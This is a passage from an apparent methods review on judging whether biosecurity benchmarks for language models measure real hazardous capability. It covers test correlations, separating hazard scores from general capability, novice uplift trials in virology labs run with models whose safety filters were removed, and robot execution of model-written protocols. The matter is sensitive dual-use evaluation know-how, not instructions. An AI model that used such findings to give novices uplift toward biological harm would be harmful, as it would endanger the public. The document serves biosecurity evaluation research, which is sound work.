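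Both remedies leave few models. Desai and colleagues' 53 models came from 31 families. If two tests correlate at 0.64, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.45 to 0.78 for 53 independent models and 0.37 to 0.81 for 31. If only 15 of those families had a model from the chosen period, the interval would be 0.19 to 0.87. Linguists have a similar problem with related languages. In *Computational Typology* (2025), a statistical model separated differences between language families from differences within them, and its estimate of one within-family correlation ranged from −0.67 to 0.98.

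Interpreting the matrix takes even more models because it requires comparing correlations. In the invented table, the multiple-choice biology test correlates at 0.64 with agentic biology, 0.60 with multiple-choice chemistry, and 0.39 with agentic chemistry. Detecting the difference between 0.64 and 0.39 with 80% probability would take about 80 independent models, while detecting the difference between 0.64 and 0.60 would take about 3,000. Averaging over many pairs of tests helps, but evaluators can't expect to settle every comparison in the matrix.

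Evaluators can also correlate changes between successive versions of a model. For each new version, the evaluator subtracts the previous version's score on each test, then checks whether the versions that improved most on one biology test also improved most on the other. This removes the effect of any lasting advantage a developer has on both tests. The evaluator must also account for the time between versions, because a longer gap usually produces larger gains on all tests.

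Changes between versions are noisier than the scores themselves. Suppose each score has a standard error of 3 points and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 12. The reliability of the scores is 144 / (144 + 9), or 0.94. If the errors are independent, a change has an error variance of 9 + 9, or 18. If the true changes have a standard deviation of only 4 points, the reliability of the measured changes is 16 / (16 + 18), or 0.47. There are also fewer changes than scores because one model in each family is the starting point, so 20 models in five families provide only 15 changes.

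Desai and colleagues checked whether their findings depended on one period by repeating the analysis on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it. They report that the findings held in both groups, which makes it less likely that progress over time explains the influence of format.

### Agreement on ranking and agreement on danger

Two tests can be perfectly correlated and still lead to different decisions. Suppose ten models score 35%, 40% and so on up to 80% on one biology test, and each scores 15 points lower on another. The tests rank the models identically. If the developer adds safeguards to every model that scores at least 50%, seven models get them under the easier test but only four under the harder one. The decisions differ for three models, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44.

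The developer could make the decisions match by lowering the second threshold to 35%. That would be reasonable if there were good evidence that a score of 50% on the first test indicated a dangerous level of help. Without that evidence, the change would only copy an arbitrary choice from one test to the other.

Tests can also rank models differently but agree on which models cross the danger threshold. All 13 models in the Beam comparison beat the expert reference on both the molecular biology test and the human pathogen test, although Beam was eighth on one and first on the other. If a developer used the expert reference as its danger threshold, the two tests would agree about every model. But this agreement is little evidence of validity, because two tests that were both too easy would also agree. Kappa is undefined here, because the agreement expected by chance is 100%, which makes the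 formula 0/0.

A poor threshold can also make tests agree. SecureBio reports that every model it tested beat the median expert on all three ABC-Bench tasks. All three required coding, which lowered the experts' scores, so the result partly reflects programming skill.

For a release decision, evaluators should report how often the tests disagree about whether a model crosses the threshold, and for which models. A cautious developer could add safeguards if a model crosses the threshold for either test. If each test misses 10% of dangerous models, this rule misses 1% when the misses are independent, but 10% when both tests miss the same models, perhaps because they share a format that hides the capability. A second test in a different format is therefore more useful than another in the same format, even if it correlates less with the first.

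Ranking matters more when a developer judges a model against others already available. Reflection assessed whether Beam would add to the risk from existing open models and concluded that its biological capabilities were "within the existing field". Beam's first place on the human pathogen test doesn't seriously challenge that conclusion, because Beam led the next model by only 0.3 points. But this comparison can't show whether the existing models are safe. If each new release is only slightly more capable than the last, each one could pass even as the models become dangerous.

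## Separating hazardous capability from general capability

Several biology tests can agree simply because they all measure a model's general capability. If a virology test ranks twenty models in the same order as a law exam, a developer who has the exam results could have predicted the virology ranking without running the test. The virology ranking therefore provides no information specific to biological hazard.

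Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the belief that two tests measure different things because they have different names. To avoid it, evaluators need discriminant evidence. The multitrait-multimethod matrix compares hazards with one another, but evaluators also need to show that a hazard score differs from the general capability factor, which affects all hazard scores.

### WMDP and general capability in 2024

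In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how strongly scores on a wide range of AI safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. They worried that developers could present ordinary improvements in their models as progress on safety.

They started with the scores of 26 open chat models on twelve general benchmarks, including MMLU, medical exam questions and school mathematics. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. This sum, the first principal component, gave each model a capabilities score. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the capabilities scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.

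The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the twelve benchmarks. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average correlation between the twelve was 0.675, which gives (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70%. So the share mostly restates the average correlation. It also depends on the number of benchmarks, since five with the same average correlation would give 74%.

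Scores on the three parts of WMDP correlated closely with the capabilities score. The table also gives their correlations with training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), which the researchers could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

| Part of WMDP | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
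| Cyber security | 0.860 | 0.857 |

The paper reports these correlations as negative because the researchers rescored every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, which on WMDP means fewer correct answers. Reversing a ranking changes only the sign of the correlation, so −0.875 for safety is the same result as 0.875 for accuracy.

The three parts of WMDP correlate with the capabilities score about as strongly as ordinary benchmarks do. Their correlations average 0.85, while those of the ordinary benchmarks average 0.83 and range from 0.615 to 0.897. All three WMDP correlations are also well above 0.675, but that comparison exaggerates the difference because 0.675 is an average between pairs of single benchmarks, and the capabilities score combines twelve and so contains less noise.

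By this measure, WMDP tested general capability about as well as the general benchmarks did. Its biology questions even correlated more strongly with the capabilities score than MMLU did (0.875 against 0.832), although MMLU was used to compute that score. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since with 26 models the 95% confidence interval for 0.875 runs from about 0.74 to 0.94. Format may also have raised WMDP's correlations, because most of the twelve benchmarks are multiple-choice too and the same shortcuts may work on them.

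The method doesn't produce high correlations for everything. On HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, the rate at which chat models resisted direct requests about biological and chemical harm correlated at only −0.09 with general capability. A model's willingness to help is therefore distinct from its knowledge, and a test that mixes the two will correlate less with general capability than its knowledge questions would alone.

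These results are for models from early 2024 and before, the strongest of which were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B. Repeating the study with current models will require harder hazard tests, because scores clustered near the top of WMDP would by themselves lower the correlation.

### What remains after removing general capability

A hazard test can follow general capability closely and still measure something else as well. Partial correlation estimates how closely two tests, x and y, would agree among models of equal general capability, g:

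r_xy·g = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

Suppose two biology hazard tests correlate at 0.85 with each other, and each correlates at 0.87 with general capability. General capability alone would make them correlate at 0.87 × 0.87, or 0.757. That leaves 0.093 for something else to explain, and the partial correlation is

(0.85 − 0.757) / (1 − 0.757) = 0.38

With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for a partial correlation of 0.38 runs from about −0.01 to 0.68, so the tests might share only general capability or a good deal of biology as well. Detecting a correlation of that size with 80% probability takes about 52 independent models. The sample in *Safetywashing* had fewer than 26 independent models, because eight were versions of Qwen1.5.

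General capability can also produce correlations between scores for different hazards. Given the correlations in the table, it alone would make WMDP's biology and chemistry scores correlate at 0.875 × 0.811, or 0.71. A correlation of 0.71 would therefore be no evidence that both scores reflect an ability specific to weapons work.

Measurement error can greatly change a partial correlation. If the capabilities score has a reliability of 0.90, correcting for this raises each hazard test's correlation with general capability from 0.87 to 0.92. General capability would then account for 0.84 of the 0.85 correlation between the hazard tests, and the partial correlation would fall almost to zero. Error in the hazard tests has the opposite effect, because it hides some of what they share.

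| Scores with a reliability of 0.90 (others free of error) | Partial correlation after correction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38 |
| General capability | 0.06 |
| Both hazard tests | 0.65 |
| All three | 0.15 |

An evaluator who reports a partial correlation should therefore report the three reliabilities with it. Without them, a reader can't tell whether 0.38 reflects shared knowledge of biology or a noisy measure of general capability.

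### Factor models and the effect of size

Latent factor models estimate capabilities and measurement error together. In the basic version,

x = Lf + e

where x is a list of one model's benchmark scores and f is a list of its unobserved capabilities. The loadings, L, are how strongly each capability affects each benchmark, and e is the part of each score that no shared capability explains. For either of the two hazard tests above, the equation could be

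score = 0.87 × general capability + 0.30 × biology capability + error

with the score and both capabilities in standard units and unrelated to each other. Squaring the loadings shows that general capability accounts for 76% of the variation in the score, biology for 9%, and error for the other 15%.

Principal component analysis has no error term. As Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, it therefore treats the quirks of a benchmark, such as an unusual answer format, as part of a model's capability. Capabilities estimated this way may fit the benchmarks in the analysis well but predict results on other benchmarks poorly.

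Kearns also objects to using ordinary factor models on AI. They were designed for people, who have no equivalent of a language model's size, which a developer can increase to improve results on nearly every test. If a factor model leaves size out, its effect may be mistaken for a capability. In one study that Kearns reviews, which covered 29 models, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

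Kearns also reviews a study by Ilić and Gignac that shows how hard it is to separate subject knowledge from general capability. They looked for separate factors for abilities such as reasoning, reading and domain knowledge across 591 models, but that structure didn't fit the data acceptably. The structure that did fit had a general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and one mixed factor for reading, writing and domain knowledge. Model size explained only 25% of the variance in the general factor, so the factor isn't just a measure of parameter count.

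Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two levels. At the first, size affects each capability:

capability = w × log(size) + residual

The weight w measures how much a capability grows with model size, and the residual allows two models of the same size to differ in that capability. At the second level, the capabilities affect the benchmark scores, and each benchmark has its own error.

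Before fitting the model, Kearns rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the limit of 100%. Leaving out two constants that differ between benchmarks, the rescaled score is

log((B − c) / (1 − B))

where B is the share of correct answers and c is the share expected from guessing. On a four-option test, 62.5% becomes log(0.375 / 0.375), or 0.

Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters scores 62.5% on a biology test, and w is 0.5. For a model ten times as large, the expected rescaled score is 0.5 × log(10), or 1.15, which converts back to 82%. If the larger model scores 86%, it has done better than its size predicts. The analysis counts the extra as biology capability if the model also does better than expected on other biology tests, and mostly as error if it does so only on this one.

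Kearns fitted the structured model to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of mostly reasoning problems. After accounting for model complexity, the structured model fitted the data better than ordinary factor models, and it removed a dominant factor that seemed to reflect the size of the open models. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately than a method based on principal components.

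These are good reasons to try the model on hazard tests, which BBH does not include. That may be difficult for the most capable models, because their developers often don't publish parameter counts. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) had them for only 13 of 39 major models. Parameter count also doesn't reflect improvements from better training data or from letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

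Removing the effect of size from a hazard score can also hide danger, because if a larger model knows more virology due to its size, an attacker can still use that knowledge. Kearns notes that the structured model does not support conclusions about cause, so it can't show how much of a hazard score is due to the AI model's size.

### How many dimensions a set of benchmarks has

General benchmarks appear to measure few separate capabilities, which makes it harder to believe that hazard tests measure another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the scores behind Epoch AI's index of model capability. The first component explained about half the variance and gave positive, fairly even weights to benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding. When Epoch AI compared the other components with those in random data, only the second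 was borderline significant.

Models scored high on that second component if they did well on agentic tasks but badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". It may therefore reflect what one company chose to work on. If a developer's priorities can produce a component, they could also make scores on two hazard tests correlate more than general capability explains. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the data look simpler than they are.

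Krakauer found an even stronger general factor, which accounted for 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models. The share fell to 77% after Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend by release date, so newer models being better at everything explains only part of the factor.

Krakauer also argues that the factor weakened as developers began to specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Two groups of seven are too small to establish a decline, and comparisons with shuffled data never confirmed a second factor.

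After subtracting the first component, Krakauer found that the ten correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. Most of this negative average comes from the subtraction itself rather than from the trade-offs Krakauer infers, such as models being better at reasoning but worse at routine calculation. The first component gave the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so each model's five remainders add up to nearly zero, and if one is positive, others have to be negative. For k benchmarks whose remainders are equally variable and sum to zero, the average correlation has to be −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five.

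Some pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59 after the subtraction, far above −0.25. Evaluators of hazard tests can avoid the problem by calculating general capability only from other benchmarks, as Ren and colleagues did.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure how many dimensions a set of scores has with a single number, effective dimensionality:

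ED = 1 / Σs_i²

Here s_i is the share of the variance that component i explains. Two equal components give 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²), or 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.2. Sha and Zhao use the result as a quick upper limit on how many independent things the scores measure.

ED was 1.7 for a public leaderboard with six benchmarks and 4,576 models. Two of the six, BBH and a harder version of MMLU called MMLU-Pro, correlated at 0.96, so averaging all six counted nearly the same information twice. The 14 subject scores within MMLU-Pro, which include biology, chemistry and economics, had an ED of only 1.1. If every pair of subjects were equally related, that would imply a correlation of about 0.95. This is discouraging for hazard tests, because models ranked in almost the same order on the biology questions as on the other subjects.

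The correlation between two benchmarks depends on which models the researcher includes. Across all 4,576 models, a mathematics benchmark and the reasoning benchmark MuSR correlated at about 0.5. In a selected group of 188, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to differences in model size. A hazard test could likewise look redundant across a varied set of models but still distinguish between models of similar size, which developers often have to choose between.

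### Two explanations for a high correlation

Scores on a hazard test may track general capability because the questions don't measure anything specific to the hazard. Models might answer them by reading carefully, eliminating weak options and using the broad science knowledge that helps on any hard exam. Treating the test as a separate measure of hazardous capability would then be an example of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two measures capture different things because they have different names.

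But general capability may also cause hazardous capability. A model that has learned from more text and reasons better will probably know more virology and be better at finding out why an experiment failed. If so, the theory predicts low discrimination, and a virology test that strong and weak models passed equally often would be suspect. Ren and colleagues interpret WMDP's correlations as evidence that the potential for misuse grows with capability, not as a fault in the benchmark.

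The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, because they would be high under either one. The answer may not matter for ranking ordinary models, since a general score would give nearly the same order without extra testing. It does matter when someone changes one capability without the other, for example by removing hazardous knowledge from a model or training it heavily on biology.

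Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which improve together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

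A general capability score would remain a good guide to the hazard in a deep world, where a developer could hardly limit a model's ability in biology without limiting its other abilities. In a contingent world, the score would mislead if a developer neglected biology or concentrated on it.

The table shows what each explanation of a biology test's scores predicts.

| Observation | If the test measures only general capability | If it measures biology that general capability improves |
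|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model further on biology alone | Its score changes no more than its scores in other subjects | Its score rises more than its scores in other subjects |
| A model scores higher than its general capability predicts | It does no better than predicted on a biology test in another format | It also does better than predicted on the other test |
| Novices work with different models of equal general capability | Their laboratory results are unrelated to the models' biology scores | They do better with models that have higher biology scores |

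Models trained on filtered data provide a particularly direct test of a biology benchmark. If the benchmark is valid, they should score lower on it than unfiltered models of equal general capability.

Experiments that change a model are more practical than larger correlation studies. Suppose the hazard score and general capability each correlate at 0.50 with novices' laboratory results, and at 0.87 with each other. Among models of equal general capability, the hazard score would correlate with the results at only

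(0.50 − 0.50 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.87²)) = 0.15

Researchers would need about 340 independent models to detect a correlation this small with 80% probability. But they can train a single model further on biology and compare its scores before and after. They should also report its general scores, in case the extra training improved or worsened its performance on all tasks.

*Safetywashing* recommends reporting a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability and designing benchmarks to keep that correlation low. Reporting the correlation suits hazard tests well, but designing for a low one could do harm, because the easiest way to lower it would be to drop questions that require reasoning, and reasoning may be part of the danger. Ren and colleagues themselves warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

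General capability probably causes much of the hazardous capability in current models, since it is hard to see how a model could reason better and know more without also getting better at biology. A test of hazardous capability should still measure something beyond general capability. WMDP's correlations give little evidence that its biology section measures more than other hard exams do, so a claim about biology needs support from experiments like those in the table.

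Whether to remove general capability from a score depends on what the score is used for. Suppose model A scores 70% on a valid biology test, the score its general capability predicts, while model B scores 60% when its general capability predicts 50%. B's result is more surprising, and its developer should check whether the training data contained unusual amounts of biology. But A can help an attacker more, so a release decision should use the full scores.

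## Testing predictions about laboratory performance in biology and chemistry

If a virology score reflects how well a model can help people in a laboratory, novices should do better work there with a high-scoring model than with a low-scoring one. Researchers can test this with harmless cells and viruses. Novices' laboratory results are among the closest measurable outcomes to the harm that a hazard benchmark is meant to predict.

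### What makes a prediction informative

A prediction is a good test of a theory if it would probably fail were the theory false. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a troubleshooting score reflects useful help and not just skill at taking tests. The evaluator predicts that novices with the higher-scoring of two models will finish more steps. If the score reflects useful help, this has an 80% chance of happening. If it doesn't, either group could come out ahead by luck, so the prediction still has a 50% chance of success. A success therefore raises the evaluator's confidence only to

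(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.62

A more specific prediction is that these novices will do better on steps that involve finding faults but not on steps that only need manual skill. Suppose this result has a 60% chance if the theory is true and a 15% chance if it is false. This prediction is more likely to fail than the vaguer one, but a success would raise the evaluator's confidence in the theory to 80%.

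The evaluator also has to state the prediction before seeing the results. In a trial that records 20 steps, the higher-scoring model will almost always lead on a few of them, so an evaluator who picks the steps afterwards can make nearly any theory look successful.

If troubleshooting scores reflect useful help, novices with higher-scoring models should finish more laboratory steps. The benefit should appear mainly in the steps that the benchmark's questions cover. It should be smaller where hands-on skill is the main obstacle, because written advice can't provide that skill.

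### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some biology questions.

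The participants had five tasks, which together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used only harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so no results from a task fed into a real product. They gave a goal but no instructions to each participant, who had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who marked the results did not know which group a sample came from.

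Before the trial, the researchers registered their main outcome, completing three core tasks: growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) completed all three. The table gives the results for each task, with most of the percentages calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

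| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
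| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with models and 62.5% of the others succeeded at growing cells, a difference that is significant at the 5% level. But the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so one significant result is only moderate evidence.

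After the trial, the researchers also analysed all five tasks together, estimating the effect on each task partly from the effects on the others. The results suggest that models make a novice about 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the true ratio is above 1. The researchers chose this analysis because so few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a registered result. It also generalises from only five tasks.

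Counting partial progress gave more consistent results. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 independent comparisons, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. An analysis that accounted for this estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

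### What such low completion rates can show

Hong and colleagues planned their trial around completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) predicted 12% with the internet and 27% with models. Both sets of expectations were far too high. Because completion rates were so much lower than planned, the trial could detect only a very large effect.

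Five people in the internet group completed the core tasks, so the difference would have been significant only if at least 13 people in the model group, or 17%, had done so. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They would have needed about 280 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

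The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the model group, so the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected is very unlikely under the trial's conditions. But they also expected models to make success 2.25 times as likely (27% divided by 12%), and that ratio is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with models, but the trial can't show whether they also overestimated how much models multiply the chance of success.

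One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), considers the result informative partly because it surprised most of the forecasters, several of whom somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk. The trial also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about, and later trials can use that rate as a starting point.

### How the theory's predictions fared

Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, ProtocolQA and a benchmark of DNA-cloning problems. The group with access to the models got through more steps, as the theory of useful help predicts, but the gain was modest.

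The results gave less support to the prediction that the benefit would appear in the steps the tests cover. Joining pieces of DNA, the task closest to the cloning benchmark, was the only one with a lower success rate in the model group. Participants' conversations show that the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may explain the result. People with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group did, but they were no quicker to ask for the right ones.

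Growing cells should have shown little benefit, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor, but it showed the clearest benefit of any task. Either written advice can replace more hands-on teaching than the theory assumes, or the task needed less of that teaching than experts thought. More than half of the internet group also succeeded, which gives some support to the second explanation.

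These are interpretations after the fact, because the researchers registered a prediction about overall success but not about which tasks would benefit most. The tasks are also hard to compare because participants chose what to work on, some tasks opened later than others, and nobody could try to produce the virus before succeeding with cells.

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate how much models help novices, because experts write the questions in technical language and can recognise a bad answer. The novices may also not have used the models effectively. For example, 40% never uploaded an image. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable relationship.

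### A fourfold gain on computer-based tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on tasks done without a laboratory. They gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with several models. Another 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and most of them did one coding task each under one of the two conditions.

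Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of being right with and without models, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase by a factor of roughly three and a half. The table shows some of the average scores.

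| Task set | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with models scored higher than experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. This is strong evidence that models can raise novices' scores on such tests. However, ten people are too few to represent novices in general, and some participants had tested language models before.

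One study used written tests, where a novice can submit the model's own answer, and the other measured laboratory work, where someone has to turn the answer into a physical result. On most of the written benchmarks, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with its help.

That difference explains why so few people completed the laboratory tasks, but it can't by itself explain why the gain was smaller. Suppose a novice must get sound advice and carry it out, and a model raises the chance of getting sound advice from 20% to 80%. If one in ten novices can carry out the advice, success rises from 2% to 8%, still a fourfold gain. Poor manual skill lowers both rates in the same proportion, so it makes the gain harder to detect without changing the ratio.

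The ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's is smaller if the internet group already has good advice. Suppose published instructions and videos give novices sound advice 60% of the time, and a model raises this to 80%. The model group then succeeds 1.33 times as often, whatever share of novices can carry the advice out. The laboratory trial fits this explanation fairly well, because both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

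The one exception in the computer-based study does too. For Long-Form Virology, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the paper describing the method they needed, and models did not improve performance. They suspect that providing the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise. However, this result is less reliable than the others because they accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants.

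Bad advice could also reduce the gain. A wrong DNA sequence loses a few marks on a written test, but in the laboratory it can ruin everything that depends on it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. It recommends measuring separately how much AI helps with finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. These separate measurements would also show which of these explanations is right.

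### Correlates of uplift

Trials are too slow to repeat for each new model. The co-author writing for METR says that developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four leading models came out while the trial was running. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* proposes using occasional trials to learn which benchmarks predict human success, then running those benchmarks on every new model.

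SecureBio calls such benchmark results "correlates of uplift", after the correlates of protection in vaccine research. A correlate of protection is an easily measured feature of the immune system, such as the level of antibodies, that predicts whether a vaccinated person will fall ill. Once trials have established the relationship, researchers can use blood samples to estimate how well a new vaccine protects people, without waiting for infections.

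To find a correlate of uplift, researchers would have to compare several models in one trial and randomly assign each participant to one of them. The table shows invented results for a single laboratory step. The matched questions cover the problems that arise in that step and are worded as a novice would word them.

| Model | Score on a general biology exam | Score on matched questions | Novices who complete the step |
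|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 32% |
| B | 80% | 45% | 38% |
| C | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| D | 90% | 60% | 45% |

Exam scores correlate at 0.86 with novices' success, and scores on the matched questions correlate at 0.99. Suppose a new model scores 95% on the exam and 50% on the matched questions. A line fitted to the exam scores predicts that 52% of novices will complete the step, while a line fitted to the matched-question scores predicts 40%. Relying on the exam could therefore make a model look considerably more helpful than it is.

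Four models are still very few. Across four models, two unrelated measures have a 5% chance of correlating more strongly than 0.95, in one direction or the other. If researchers tried 20 unrelated benchmarks, they could expect about one to correlate that strongly by chance. They would have to confirm the chosen benchmark by using it to predict the results of a later trial with different models. The METR post suggests running trials about twice a year, which would allow such tests.

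Records of individual steps would supply many comparisons for each model instead of one. They would also show whether novices failed because the model was wrong, because they misunderstood it or because they made a manual error. A benchmark can directly predict only the failures that occur because the model was wrong. If most failures came from manual errors, even a perfect measure of a model's advice would correlate weakly with success.

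The 2025 trial can't be used to identify a correlate, even though its records are detailed. Participants in the model group could switch among all the available models, so the researchers can't tell how many people each model would have helped. The trial only compares having models with not having them, which gives two data points, and any benchmark on which models beat novices with the internet would fit both perfectly.

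New models became available during the trial, with GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. But participants were also gaining experience and starting new tasks, so a rise in success after day 28 would not show that GPT-5 was more helpful than earlier models.

Researchers could still use the records for a more modest check by collecting the questions on which a model misled someone, putting them to a newer model and having experts mark the answers. A commenter on SecureBio's proposal suggests this but warns that working out what a participant would have done with the better answer takes many assumptions. The check could show that a newer model avoids a particular mistake, but not how many more novices would succeed.

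A full trial of several models would be expensive. Detecting a difference between completion rates of 60% and 75% with 80% probability takes about 150 people per model, so a trial of four models would need about 600. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to develop the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. SecureBio points out that running a finished benchmark on another model costs much less than developing it, while a new trial needs new participants. According to the METR post, however, most benchmarks become too easy for new models within months, which makes the yearly costs more similar.

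A correlate might also stop predicting laboratory performance when models change. Researchers can misjudge a new vaccine from antibody levels if it protects people in some other way. Similarly, matched questions that predict how much a chat model helps might not predict the benefit of a model that monitors the laboratory bench through a camera and interrupts when it detects a mistake. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the trials even after finding a good correlate.

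### Laboratory checks of what models write

Researchers can also give a model's instructions to a robot, which tests the instructions without depending on a novice's skill. In ABC-Bench's three robot runs, o4-mini-high worked out the volumes from the manufacturer's instructions, the positions of the materials and photographs of the robot's work surface. Its most frequent errors were in the robot's programming commands, such as incorrect equipment names, and it corrected them after seeing the error message once.

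Liu and colleagues confirmed the three successes by sequencing the DNA. Three successes leave the true success rate quite uncertain, since a system that works 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. Assembling a kit's standard DNA is also easier than assembling an unfamiliar sequence.

The success rate was higher in the laboratory than in the benchmark's simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model did not always test its script in the simulator before submitting it, whereas in the laboratory the person kept returning error messages until the script ran. The benchmark may therefore understate what a model can do with an ordinary person's help, which makes a low score less reassuring. SecureBio cautions that the results do not show that AI has definitively made it easier to develop a biological weapon, because the three tasks do not cover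 many of the obstacles.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes other systems whose text output has led to physical results. BioMARS, which connects AI agents to a two-armed robot, grew cells about as successfully as people do by hand. Junior researchers successfully edited genes using CRISPR-GPT, which plans gene-editing experiments. In chemistry, ChemCrow combined GPT-4 with specialist software and a robotic platform to plan and carry out syntheses, and Coscientist used GPT-4 to design, run and improve reactions on automated equipment.

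These demonstrations show that a system can do the work at least once under favourable conditions. To validate a benchmark, researchers need to compare models. They could connect several models to the same equipment, ask each to make the same harmless compounds, and check whether the models with higher chemistry scores succeed more often. They would have to test each model with the software it will use, because specialist tools can make up for knowledge that the model lacks. Scores on WMDP's chemistry questions might therefore be poor predictors of laboratory success, since models usually answer those questions without tools.

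A chemistry trial with novices could follow the design of the biology trial. Participants would make a harmless compound with help from different models, and instruments would measure the product's yield and purity. If a benchmark's purification questions are valid, novices whose models score higher on them should get purer products, but those scores should be less predictive of success at other steps. WMDP has too few purification questions to test this prediction, so the researchers would have to write more.

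### From harmless success to harm

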